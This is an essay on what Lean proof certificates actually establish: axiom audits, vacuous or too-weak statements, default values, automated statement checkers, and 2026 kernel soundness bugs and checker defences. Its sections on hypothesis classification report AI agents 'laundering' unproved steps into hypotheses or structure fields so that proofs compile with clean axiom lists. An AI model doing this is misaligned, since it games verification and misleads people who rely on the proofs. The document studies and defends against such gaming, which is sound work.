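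The website marked five missions as proved, and three of those establish the full claim. The largest κ among the three is 2⁻¹²⁹, so these results matter for theory rather than for multiplication in practice.

The proposals with zeros in the last row each depend on five unproved assumptions that the Lean target leaves out. Leaving out assumptions makes a statement stronger, so a proof of the target would establish more than the proposal does. Mickus and Petkevičius give these proposals no credit because they can't support the stronger target, and mark their scores with an asterisk. But `dim_cat` gets a zero for nearly the opposite reason, that it proves too little, so anyone who reports these scores should include the reasons.

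A high score also doesn't show that a theorem is useful. In a session on one of the open missions, an agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 theorems that the website accepted, all using only the standard axioms. None would help prove the mission's target. Two described the wrong object, because the agent had assumed that 1,152 was the number of input vectors when it was the number of coefficients of a polynomial.

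A single auditor judged whether the statements were faithful, so we don't know how often a second person would disagree. Mickus and Petkevičius relied on the website's checks of other people's proofs instead of recompiling those proofs. They studied only one campaign, and nothing in it reached level 4. They confirmed that capping special cases at 1 instead of 2 would leave the count of three unchanged, but that result was inevitable, since those two missions fall short under either cap.

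A language model might serve as a second auditor. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva et al., 2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that compares the theorems in a paper with the statements in a Lean project. It gives each theorem a state, ranging from "missing" to "formalized", and a separate program looks for `sorry` in the proofs. Two people agreed on the correct states for 98 items, and the tool matched them on about 92% with either GPT-6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, half of the items had no counterpart in Lean, and these were easy to recognise.

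GPT-6 Sol was right every time it labelled an item "formalized", but it recognised only 52% of the formalized items. Gemini recognised 86% of them, but about 18% of its "formalized" labels were wrong. These percentages are rough because only seven items were actually formalized. GPT-6 Sol, the stricter model, seems preferable for an audit, because a person can check an unnecessary warning in a few minutes, while a missed error may never be found.

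### Grading what people have read

Li and Zhang (2026), in *GenLimitLib*, grade the human checking itself. Their Lean library covers 30 papers on language generation in the limit, a theory about when a program that sees examples from an unknown language can learn to produce new ones. It tracks 405 claims from these papers, of which 217 are fully in Lean and another 82 partly. AI wrote much of the Lean code, and people then audited it at one of three levels, each of which includes the one before:

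| Audit level | What a person has compared with the paper |
|---|---|
| 1 | The assumptions, inputs, outputs and conclusions of the theorem |
| 2 | The algorithm as well |
| 3 | The intermediate lemmas and how they depend on each other as well |

Level 3 covers exactly the material that Mickus and Petkevičius think nobody needs to read. Both positions make sense because they serve different purposes. The kernel's check and a faithful statement are enough if we only want to know whether a theorem is true, but to find out whether the paper's own argument works, we also have to compare the lemmas.

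One of the 30 papers shows why this can matter. Its proof maintains an ordered list of languages and stores some information about each when it enters the list. The paper claims that the stored information remains the best available as the list grows. Li and Zhang found a counterexample with just two infinite languages that share no strings. They repaired the proof without changing the algorithm or the theorem. Someone who compared only the theorem's statement with its Lean version would have found nothing wrong, because the theorem is true.

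The library also stores a fingerprint of every statement and definition that an audit covered. If one of them changes, the library marks only the affected audits for review. Any scheme that depends on human judgement could use similar fingerprints, since an edit to a definition in another file can make a faithful statement unfaithful.

### The disagreement over custom axioms

All these schemes let a program check the proof and leave the meaning of the statement to a person or a language model. They differ on what to do when a proof uses an axiom that the project itself declared:

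| Scheme | Treatment of a project's own axiom |
|---|---|
| Koomullil | Acceptable if the certificate declares it |
| ProofVMM | Level 1 for a proof that uses it, and at most level 2 for anything built on that proof |
| LeanTrail | Counts as complete, although the tool can print the axiom's name |
| GenLimitLib | Not allowed in the library's experiments on AI-written proofs |

LeanTrail's approach is hard to defend as a general rule, and Venturim and colleagues list it among the tool's limitations. The approach made no difference in their tests because none of the three projects declared any axioms.

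Under ProofVMM's strict rule, level 3 means the same thing in every project. The rule would also have kept `innerProd_sub` out of level 3 even if nobody had noticed that the axiom is false. But a theorem that depends on an oracle axiom could never get past level 2, however good the evidence for the oracle. That would make the scale nearly useless for systems that process text.

Authors can avoid this by turning the oracle into a hypothesis. Mickus and Petkevičius allow a level 3 theorem to have hypotheses if they are part of the source claim, so "if these texts are paraphrases, then the scores stay close" could qualify. A hypothesis is also safer than an axiom. If a hypothesis is false in some case, the theorem doesn't apply to that case, whereas a false axiom can undermine every theorem in the project.

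By permitting declared axioms, Koomullil gets a list of assumptions that a program can check. A hospital, for example, could automatically reject any certificate that depends on an oracle it hasn't tested. If the same assumptions were hypotheses, they would not appear in the axiom list, and someone would have to find them in the theorem's statement.

That also makes it easy to hide unfinished work in the hypotheses. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*, used a team of AI agents to translate results from a statistics textbook into Lean. They warn of "hypothesis laundering", in which an agent that can't prove a step may add it to the theorem as another hypothesis. The file still compiles, contains no `sorry` and has a clean axiom list.

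One remedy is to have an auditor agent classify the hypotheses as well. It puts each one into one of four classes: stated in the textbook, implied by the textbook, required to express the claim in Lean, or unsupported. The auditor must quote the relevant passage and give the page. If a hypothesis is unsupported, the agents must remove it, justify it as required by Lean, or escalate the problem before other proofs depend on it.

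## Assumptions that the axiom list does not show

Hypothesis laundering does not show up in the axiom list, and neither do many assumptions that people make openly. Lean has at least four ways to write down an assumption, and `#print axioms` reports only one of them.

### One assumption in four forms

One such assumption is that a chip's addition matches its mathematical model. In this code, `chipAdd` stands for whatever the chip returns, and natural numbers replace the chip's 32-bit numbers to keep the example short.

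```lean
opaque chipAdd : Nat → Nat → Nat
def modelAdd (a b : Nat) : Nat := a + b
def Matches : Prop := ∀ a b, chipAdd a b = modelAdd a b

axiom chip_ok : Matches
theorem by_axiom (a : Nat) : chipAdd a 0 = a := chip_ok a 0

theorem by_hypothesis (h : Matches) (a : Nat) : chipAdd a 0 = a := h a 0

class ChipOK : Prop where
  ok : Matches
theorem by_class [ChipOK] (a : Nat) : chipAdd a 0 = a := ChipOK.ok a 0

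structure Device where
  serial : Nat
  ok : Matches
theorem by_field (d : Device) (a : Nat) : chipAdd a 0 = a := d.ok a 0
```

| Form of the assumption | Output of `#print axioms` |
|---|---|
| Axiom | `'by_axiom' depends on axioms: [chip_ok]` |
| Hypothesis | `'by_hypothesis' does not depend on any axioms` |
| Type-class instance | `'by_class' does not depend on any axioms` |
| Field of a structure | `'by_field' does not depend on any axioms` |

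All four theorems are useless if the chip adds incorrectly, but the assumption that it adds correctly is easier to notice in some than in others. The hypothesis `h` is plainly visible. The square brackets around `ChipOK` tell Lean to find the instance automatically, so people who use the theorem never have to type it. The assumption is hardest to spot in `by_field`, because `d : Device` looks like ordinary data and only the definition of `Device` shows that it contains a claim about the chip.

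TorchLean's assumption about 32-bit arithmetic takes the third form. The theorems about addition and division in its *BugZoo*, a file of known pitfalls, depend on this assumption.

The assumption comes back into the list if someone applies the theorem to the actual chip:

```lean
theorem on_chip (a : Nat) : chipAdd a 0 = a := by_hypothesis chip_ok a
```

The statement of `on_chip` has no remaining conditions, so the fact about the chip had to come from a proof or an axiom. It came from the axiom `chip_ok`, which the audit prints. An auditor who checks only the general theorem will miss this axiom.

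### Opaque functions and foreign code

The name `chipAdd` doesn't appear in any of the four outputs either. According to *Definitions* in The Lean Language Reference, Lean permits an opaque constant only if its type has at least one element. Unlike an axiom, an opaque constant therefore can't introduce a contradiction. The kernel can use the type of `chipAdd` but not its values, so without `Matches` nobody could prove that `chipAdd 2 2` is 4.

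Like every Lean function, though, `chipAdd` gives equal outputs for equal inputs. If `gpuSum` is an opaque function that stands for a sum on a graphics processor (GPU), then `gpuSum x = gpuSum x` has a one-word proof and an empty axiom list. Yet some GPU sums vary from run to run on the same input. Declaring `gpuSum` as a function therefore assumes that the routine is deterministic, although no axiom or hypothesis states this.

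A related problem is that a theorem about a Lean definition can be correct and still not describe the running program if C code runs in place of that definition. For example, `BaseIO.asTask`, which starts a background task, has a simple definition in Lean, but Jon Eugster pointed out on Lean's discussion forum that this definition is only a placeholder for type checking and that a C function runs instead. A separate command, `#print opaques`, lists the opaque definitions behind a declaration but skips those that occur only inside proofs, so it is more useful on the program than on a theorem about it.

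### Hypotheses or named axioms

In the chip example, suppose that compiled programs run `chipAdd` on the real chip, and that a fault makes the chip return 5 for 2 + 2. Native evaluation could then prove `chipAdd 2 2 = 5`. Together with `chip_ok`, this gives 4 = 5, which makes every statement provable in every file that imports the axiom. If the project had used a hypothesis instead of an axiom, the same calculation would only show that `Matches` is false, so `by_hypothesis` would not apply to this chip.

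The drawback of hypotheses is that they accumulate. A realistic theorem may have a dozen, mostly technical, and every theorem that uses it must prove or repeat them. Readers skim long signatures and can miss a hypothesis, whereas the audit always lists a named axiom that the proof uses.

A reasonable compromise is to prove the general theorems with hypotheses and to declare the axioms in one final file about a particular deployment, as `on_chip` does. Nothing else imports that file, so a false axiom in it can't affect the library. An audit of the final theorem then lists the assumptions about the deployment.

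*Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (Kirsch, 2026) relies on hypotheses throughout. The paper describes a platform that answers questions about programs, such as whether any input makes a program fail, by translating the programs into languages that automatic solvers can handle. A program may go through several translations, and each could be wrong, so Kirsch grades the translations by the evidence behind them and proves in Lean how the grades combine.

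If the solver finds an input that makes the program fail, the platform runs the original program on that input. Let I(p) be the behaviour that the platform's interpreter reports for program p, sem(p) the behaviour that the language's definition prescribes, and φ the failure. The theorem is roughly

$$\big(\forall p,b:\; I(p)=b \Rightarrow \mathrm{sem}(p)=b\big),\quad I(p_0)=b,\quad \varphi(b)\;\Longrightarrow\;\varphi(\mathrm{sem}(p_0)).$$

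The run establishes the last two hypotheses, so only the first, that the interpreter is correct, has to be trusted. The hypotheses don't mention the translators or the solver because a mistake in one of them can't lead to a false report of failure, though it could cause a real failure to be missed.

If the solver reports that no input makes the program fail, there is no failing input to run the program on. The theorem for this case has much stronger hypotheses, including that every translation preserves the program's behaviour on all inputs and that the solver's answer is correct. But the axiom lists hardly differ, since the first theorem uses no axioms and the second uses only `propext`. Anyone who compared only the two lists would conclude that the answers deserve about the same trust.

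Kirsch writes that a statement's trusted base "is literally its hypothesis list". This is slightly too strong, because the definitions matter as well, but the hypothesis list is a much better guide than the axiom list. For example, Kirsch models each component as a Lean function, which makes it deterministic by definition. The real components are Python programs, so the platform tests whether they are deterministic by running them twice and comparing the outputs. AI agents wrote all the code, including the Lean proofs, and no human reviewed it for semantic correctness. Anyone using the theorems would therefore have to read the statements and definitions first.

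### Theorems that cover no cases

Here is a safety theorem with an empty axiom list:

```lean
def inRange  (v : Nat) : Prop := v ≤ 30
def assistOn (v : Nat) : Prop := 40 ≤ v
def stopDist (v : Nat) : Nat := 3 * v

theorem stops_in_time (v d : Nat) (h₁ : inRange v) (h₂ : assistOn v) :
    stopDist v ≤ d :=
  absurd (show 40 ≤ 30 from Nat.le_trans h₂ h₁) (by decide)
```

A theorem states that a car stops within d metres if its speed is in range and its brake assistant is on. Its author wrote the speed limit in metres per second and the assistant's threshold in kilometres per hour, so the hypotheses require the same number to be at most 30 and at least 40. No car can meet both conditions, so the theorem holds for every d, even 0, which should make a reader suspicious. Yakov Pechersky gave a much shorter example of this kind on Lean's forum in 2022. He proved 3 = 4 from the hypothesis 1 = 2, and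 Lean reported that the proof used no axioms.

The direct test is to exhibit an instance, which here means proving

```lean
∃ v, inRange v ∧ assistOn v
```

No value of v meets both conditions, and trying to find one reveals the mistake. Forty kilometres per hour is about 11 metres per second, so the threshold should be 12, and v = 25 then meets both conditions. The old proof no longer works because it relied only on the contradiction. The theorem also needs the condition that d is at least 90.

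Contradictions also get into serious projects. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, two functions from optics. An AI judge had accepted the statement as faithful, but two of the theorem's hypotheses, on the order and completeness of the list of zeros, contradicted each other. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports a problem about the smallest period N of a sequence. The problem assumed that no smaller number was a period, but under the Lean definition 0 was a period of every sequence, so no positive N could satisfy this assumption.

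Mei and Douglas now replace a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless proposition and check whether the old proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never used the conclusion, and the hypotheses are probably contradictory. The proof of `stops_in_time` would still compile, so it would fail this check. A theorem can pass the check and still have hypotheses that nothing satisfies. Giving one example that satisfies all the hypotheses rules this out.

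An instance that satisfies a theorem's assumptions can be hard to build. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) formalizes a theorem about a class of curved spaces and takes several published results as hypotheses. The theorem would be vacuous if one of those results were false as formalized, or if no space met the Lean definitions. The authors consider constructing the known examples in Lean more important than proving more of the published results, because the examples would show that some spaces meet the definitions.

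An instance that meets a theorem's conditions may still be irrelevant in practice. For example, if 0 were the only speed that met the conditions, the theorem would apply only to stationary cars.

### Default values

Functions in Lean must return a value for every input, so Lean and Mathlib use default values where an operation would otherwise be undefined. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list three that often cause trouble: 2/0 is 0, the real square root of −1 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers. These conventions are consistent and often convenient, but they can change the meaning of a familiar formula.

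Suppose an agent's violation rate is the number of forbidden calls divided by the total number of calls, and a theorem bounds this rate by 1%. Lean defines 0/0 as 0, so the theorem holds for an untested agent that has made no calls. Similarly, the toy classifier from earlier has natural-number scores, and Lean's subtraction on natural numbers never goes below 0. A theorem that the margin `cat x - dog x` is at least 0 is therefore true for any two scores. Stating that the margin is greater than 0 would avoid this problem.

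Exponents are easier to get wrong. Consider a bound on a network's error after n training steps:

```lean
err n ≤ 10 / (n : ℝ) ^ (1/7)
```

In ordinary mathematics, the bound falls to 1 after ten million steps. But Lean treats the exponent as a natural number unless its type is specified, so 1/7 rounds down to 0. Since n⁰ is 1, the bound is always 10, and the theorem no longer implies that training reduces the error. Writing the exponent as `(1/7 : ℝ)` fixes the problem.

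Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search for such patterns. For example, the program tries to prove that each division's denominator isn't zero, and reports the division if it can't. Across 13 versions of five popular sets of Lean problems, the programs reported 4,833 possible defects of various kinds and mechanically certified 398 of them. The counts include some problems more than once because some sets are copies of others, so they are not error rates. *Fyan* (2026) describes an AI audit that also flags a division if the source text never excludes a zero denominator.

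Sometimes a definition needs an extra condition to keep its usual meaning. Mathlib defines the integral of a function with no finite integral as 0. A definition in Wei and colleagues' statistics library requires a certain integral to become small. A function with no finite integral would otherwise meet this requirement automatically, so they added a field that rules this out.

A definition can also be empty from the start. *Lean-GAP* (2026) reports 14 cases in which a language model defined a problem's central concept as `True`. Any theorem concluding that something satisfies the concept is then trivial, but a reader who looks only at the theorem could miss the fault because it is in the definition.

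### Properties that are too weak

Suppose someone proves that, for every image where an image classifier has a clear winner among the labels, there is some ε > 0 such that changing each pixel by at most ε does not alter the label. The hypotheses are consistent and the definitions are right, but the theorem is true of every network built from linear layers and ReLUs, including one with random weights. Such a network is a continuous function, so a small enough change to the input cannot change which label wins. The theorem becomes informative only if it fixes ε, for instance at 1/255.

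The LeanTrail paper contains a real case of this mistake. The source required one constant c that works for all sets A and sizes N, but the Lean statement, which differed only in the order of its quantifiers, let c depend on A and N.

A useful test is to apply the statement to a system that should fail it. If the proof works equally well for random weights, the property is no reason to trust the trained network. People also have to check whether the property rules out the behavior they are worried about, because in the agent experiment six unsafe actions got through with axiom-free proofs.

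### Checking statements by machine

In *ProofPatch*, Che, Xu and colleagues (2026) present a tool that looks for these faults by modifying a statement and having Lean check the result. The tool can drop a hypothesis, replace the conclusion with `False`, or search for a counterexample. They ran it on 1,527 Lean statements that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to a text.

The tool found a counterexample or contradictory hypotheses in 47 statements, and the labels disagreed with it on only two. Both are false at n = 0, so the labels may well be wrong. But the tool finds only 5% of the unfaithful statements, or 8% if removable hypotheses also count as evidence. Che and colleagues explain that the others are true and consistent but about the wrong thing, which nobody can discover without reading the original text.

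Language models can read the text and they catch far more, but they also make mistakes more often. The model that Che and colleagues used as a judge was right on about 85% of statements overall. However, only 40 of the 78 graduate-level statements it labeled unfaithful were actually unfaithful.

Mei and Douglas combine both approaches. One model compares the Lean statement with the text directly. Another translates the statement back into English without seeing the comments, and a judge compares the translation with the original text. Where possible, a program also evaluates both sides of an equation at sample points. A statement has to pass every check.

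| Source of the statements | Wrong among accepted: one judge | Wrong among accepted: all checks | Correct but flagged: one judge | Correct but flagged: all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 15.7% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 45.1% |
| Graduate problems | 4.4% | 1.9% | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| Undergraduate problems | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 14.7% |

The combination misses fewer errors but wrongly flags many more correct statements. Some of the gain must come from asking language models twice rather than from the mechanical checks. The trade still seems worthwhile for a safety claim, since a false alarm only means some extra reading.

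In tests of LeanTrail, Venturim and colleagues report that Gemini 3.8 Flash made such errors in both directions, overrating 4.4% of items and underrating 3.7%. GPT-6 Sol never overrated an item but underrated 7.5%, usually over differences the human annotators thought immaterial, such as a rounded threshold. Repeated runs of the same model agreed on at least 96 of the 98 items, so rerunning it would catch very few errors. Venturim and colleagues recommend that a person confirm every item the tool marks as formalized, which is the kind of judgement behind ProofVMM's credited score.

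### Classifying hypotheses and fields

Wei and colleagues' auditor agent, which sorts hypotheses into four classes, caught unsupported assumptions in their own project. One theorem uses a loss function, which measures how bad an error in an estimate is. The textbook requires this function to be "bowl-shaped", which allows a loss that is always zero. When the agents got stuck on the proof, they added four conditions, including one that the loss grows without limit as the error grows. The proof then compiled with a clean axiom list, but the theorem excluded cases that the textbook covers. The auditor classified all four conditions as unsupported, and the agents had to find another proof.

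In a second theorem, the agents moved two unsupported conditions from the hypotheses into structure fields. The theorem's signature looked right again, and the axiom list still hadn't changed. Wei and colleagues call this "definition drift". The auditor detected this because it classifies the fields of the project's own structures the same way it classifies hypotheses.

Extra hypotheses can be legitimate. The textbook's proof of the first of these theorems begins by assuming two further conditions that the theorem statement omits. In the second theorem, the phrase "covariance matrix" implies that certain averages are finite. The auditor accepts such conditions. It also judges whether all the hypotheses can be true at once, though an example that satisfies them all would be stronger evidence than an agent's opinion.

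A count of unfinished proofs can be equally misleading. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng et al., 2026) describes a project in which AI agents formalized a long proof from quantum computing. At the end of April 2026, only one explicit `sorry` remained, but 114 of the 283 target declarations were still unsettled. In one, an agent had assumed that an object existed when the lemma was supposed to construct it. In another, an agent had defined an operator as the expression that the original proof shows it to equal. Repairing the statements was progress, even though it raised the number of `sorry`s from one to ten. The project now has a program that flags any hypothesis that merely repeats the theorem's conclusion.

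### What a person still has to read

Che and colleagues distinguish two kinds of declarations that a theorem can depend on. Statement dependencies are the definitions used in its statement, the definitions those use, and so on. Proof dependencies occur only in the proof. Changing a proof dependency can break the proof, in which case the kernel rejects it, but it can't change what the theorem means, so someone reviewing the theorem's meaning can skip the proof and its lemmas.

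For `stops_in_time`, the reviewer has to read the statement and three short definitions. A theorem about a network requires more reading, including the definition of every layer, the graph semantics, the source of the parameters, the input region, the hypotheses, any type classes in square brackets, and the fields of every structure. If the audit prints a custom axiom, the reviewer must also read its statement.

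Even the symbols need attention, because a Lean file can give them new meanings:

```lean
structure Speed where
  value : Nat
instance : LE Speed := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩
theorem within_limit (v limit : Speed) : v ≤ limit := trivial
```

The second declaration defines v ≤ w as true for any two speeds, so every car is within every limit, and the axiom list is empty. The Lean Language Reference advises anyone unsure what a theorem means to investigate all the definitions the theorem refers to, and to take particular care with custom notation and type classes. Some external checkers can print a statement in a raw form that changes to the notation don't affect.

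The text a reader has to check is still far shorter than the proof. Wei and colleagues' library has about 80,700 lines, with roughly 240 definitions and a thousand theorems and lemmas. Their printed record of the five main theorems' statements and the project's own definitions behind them takes up less than a thousand lines. They leave out Mathlib's definitions because they trust Mathlib. With every symbol fully expanded, the record would have about 100,000 lines and nobody could read it.

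However, a reviewer may need to read a theorem again after the library changes. Che and colleagues examined 229 revisions of Mathlib files, assuming that a reviewer had approved every theorem beforehand. The revisions changed the meaning or underlying definitions of 118 theorems, at least as far as the kernel could detect, and in 78 of these the text of the statement did not change.

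## Errors in the proof checker

Reviewers can skip a proof and read only its statement because the kernel has checked the proof. The axiom search also relies on the kernel, since it follows the names inside declarations the kernel has accepted. If the kernel wrongly accepts a proof of `False`, anyone can use it to derive any theorem. `#print axioms` will then show nothing unusual, because nobody declared an axiom.

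A soundness bug is an error that lets a checker accept a false theorem. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), an account of writing a new Lean checker, says that for many years people found very few in Lean. In the summer of 2026, people using AI models found several within weeks.

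### The bugs of July and August 2026

Lean's developers released the first fix on 22 July. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The kernel allowed one kind of definition to contain a variable that nothing had introduced. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that an attacker could use this to get any theorem accepted, but only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already has more direct ways to do this, so the bug added little danger.

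The second bug attracted more attention because it came to light through a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Ramana Kumar published the disproof on 25 July. It was written in Lean with AI assistance and contained no `sorry`. Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

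De Moura later published a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The fault was in the handling of inductive types, which are defined by a list of constructors. The natural numbers, for example, are defined by zero and the successor function. A nested inductive type contains itself inside another type, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such a type into a simpler form, and in doing so it dropped certain arguments without checking them. Lean's ordinary front end does check them, so only a program that sent a declaration straight to the kernel could exploit the gap. De Moura calls this an error in the implementation, not in Lean's theory.

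Nanoda did check those arguments, but the version that accepted the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which its developers had already fixed. The disproof exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. A third checker, Carneiro's lean4lean, shared the official kernel's bug because Carneiro had ported that part of the code. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour and released it the same day.

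Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more bugs, which he had found using the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes the 21 August patch that first included the fixes. Version 4.34.0 later included them too.

| First fixed in | What went wrong | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | The kernel allowed a stray variable in one kind of definition | Not reported |
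| 4.32.2 | It skipped a check on nested inductive types | lean4lean shared the bug, nanoda did not |
| 4.33.1 | Its answers about equality depended on earlier questions | nanoda caught both known exploits |
| 4.33.1 | It failed to reject a certain kind of malformed expression | nanoda shared the bug, lean4lean probably did not |
| 4.33.1 | A counter in Lean's runtime overflowed and corrupted memory | nanoda was unaffected |

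The equality bug came from a reasonable shortcut. The kernel constantly has to check whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes fails to recognise equal ones. To save time, the kernel stored the pairs that had passed and combined them, so after accepting a = b and b = c it would also accept a = c. That inference is mathematically sound, but the test on its own might have failed to recognise a = c, so the kernel could reject a = c at one moment and accept it at another. Selsam's models used that inconsistency to derive a contradiction.

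The table is not complete. The Lean Language Reference lists three further soundness problems among the fixes in version 4.33.0.

A false theorem proved using any of the bugs in the table would have had a clean axiom list, because none of the bugs requires a custom axiom, `sorry` or native evaluation, which are what an audit looks for. An auditor of the Collatz disproof would have seen a complete proof with no suspicious axioms.

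### Two errors outside the kernel

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits showed a few lines of Lean that appeared to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the fault was in a function that extracts part of a string. For an extremely large starting position, the function's definition in Lean's logic gave the empty string, but its compiled code returned the whole original string. Proving one result by ordinary evaluation and the other by native evaluation yielded a proof that an empty string equals a non-empty one.

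The kernel had made no mistake. The trick required native evaluation, so it showed up in the axiom list, which contained `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1` in addition to the three standard axioms. A script that permits only the standard axioms would have rejected the proof. A developer proposed a fix for the memory error about 90 minutes after the report, and another developer removed the remaining mismatch between the definition and the compiled code five days later.

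The overflow that a Claude agent found beneath the verified compression library in April 2026 was in Lean's runtime, not its proof checker. To store n bytes, the runtime set aside 24 + n bytes. A 64-bit machine can't represent a number as large as 2⁶⁴, so if n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23. The program then tried to read an enormous amount of data into a 23-byte space. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that the error affected every version of Lean 4 released until then. Listing the compression theorem's axioms could not have revealed the error, because the theorem is about a Lean function, not the C++ code that stores its data.

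A runtime error can also become a soundness bug, because the official kernel uses the same runtime. In the case in the last row of the table, an attacker using a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory could extend the memory corruption into a proof of `False`. The kernel also depends on GMP, an outside library for arithmetic with very large whole numbers. GMP versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean's results wrong in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had been using version 6.1.2. The August patch required the newer version.

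### Checking a proof again

The Lean Language Reference recommends different checks for honest and malicious proofs. An honest proof may contain mistakes, but its author is trying to prove the theorem. A malicious proof is written to trick the system, and the manual includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category.

The simplest extra check is replay. When Lean builds a project, it saves the finished declarations in files. A tool called lean4checker reads those files and passes every declaration through the kernel again. This can catch errors missed during the build, because a tactic can use a low-level function to add a theorem to Lean's environment without sending it to the kernel.

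Replay uses the official kernel, so it would have accepted the Collatz disproof a second time. It also assumes that the saved files are well formed. Building an attacker's project can itself run harmful code, and any later check on that machine is unreliable if that happens.

A second tool, comparator, deals with these problems. It works as follows:

1. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem's statement and the definitions it needs, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
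2. Comparator builds the submitted solution in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can do to the machine.
3. It exports the finished statements and proofs as plain data, with nothing in it that could run.
4. Outside the sandbox, it compares the solution's statement, and every definition beneath it, with the challenge.
5. It rejects the solution if the proof uses an axiom that is not on a permitted list.
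6. It sends the proof to one or more kernels.

For the toy image classifier, the challenge file could be

```lean
def cat (x : Nat) : Nat := x + 511
def dog (x : Nat) : Nat := 2 * x
theorem always_cat (x : Nat) (h : x ≤ 255) : dog x < cat x := sorry
```

Comparator would reject a solution that changed 511 to 600, gave `<` a new meaning or relied on the false axiom `pixel_max`. It would also reject one that added the hypothesis x ≤ 100, so it stops hypothesis laundering as long as the statement in the challenge file is correct.

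The Collatz bug could still get past comparator with the official kernel, because the fault was in the last step. To prevent this, users can add the `--paranoid` flag, which makes comparator use several kernels. A false proof then has to exploit a bug in every one. Lean now comes with five kernels, and Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection anyone can add to.

More checkers don't help much if they share code or ideas. Lean4lean inherited the nested-type bug from the official kernel, and nanoda independently had the same problem with malformed expressions. For each of the last four bugs in the table, though, either nanoda or lean4lean seems to have been free of that bug, so running current versions of both alongside the official kernel would probably have caught all four. Using current versions matters because the Collatz disproof depended on an old version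 of nanoda.

### Verified kernels

A stronger remedy is to prove that a checker never accepts a false theorem. Breitner's first attempt, which he began with Claude at the end of July, was a modified version of nanoda that justified each of its steps. It treated every Lean expression as the name of a set. When it simplified one expression to another, it had to prove, in a small separate system for set theory, that both named the same set. Each accepted proof would then come with its own justification, so nobody would have to trust the checker's code in general.

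This design worked on a large part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use, and Breitner abandoned it. The work produced a tool, lean-inductive-models, that rebuilds complicated inductive types out of a few basic ones and proves that the rebuilt types behave as Lean's rules require. The tool catches both exploits that an OpenAI agent made from the equality bug.

He then wrote con-leche, a checker written in Lean that has a general proof of correctness. Lean now includes con-leche and con-ron, a verified checker written in Rust. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that both have a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, as long as set theory is consistent. These proofs cover both errors in the checkers' algorithms and flaws in Lean's logic.

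*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains why testing cannot remove the need to trust a checker. One wrongly accepted proof shows that a checker is unsound, but soundness is a claim about every possible input, so no finite number of successful tests establishes it. A proof can establish it, but only within some theory, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

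The consistency of Lean's logic is usually judged relative to set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into the strengthened set theory. An inconsistency in Lean's logic would therefore probably be a problem for much of mathematics too. Of the assumptions listed, the consistency of Lean's logic seems the least worrying.

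Users of comparator still have to trust its code, the sandbox and the challenge file, and assume that no bug affects all the chosen kernels at once. Even with a correctness proof for a kernel, they normally still have to trust the compiler and the hardware.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), the release consisted of Lean source code and a four-page announcement, with no paper. Alpöge had tried to produce a readable version, but the attempt passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). Confidence in the result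 therefore had to come from checking the Lean code.

Eight days earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had listed questions to ask about such claims, beginning with whether the Lean statement is the right one and whether the code compiles. Compiling is difficult for a proof as large as the Fermat proof. The post's author had run out of memory while trying to compile its 13 million lines, and succeeded only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

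Andrew Sutherland of MIT, using Claude Code, ran most of the checks on the Riemann proof within hours. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports these results for the hypothesis and four related theorems:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | No errors |
| Axiom audit of the five theorems | Only the three standard axioms |
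| Replay of every file | No rejections |
| nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| con-leche's comparison with the challenge file | All five statements match |
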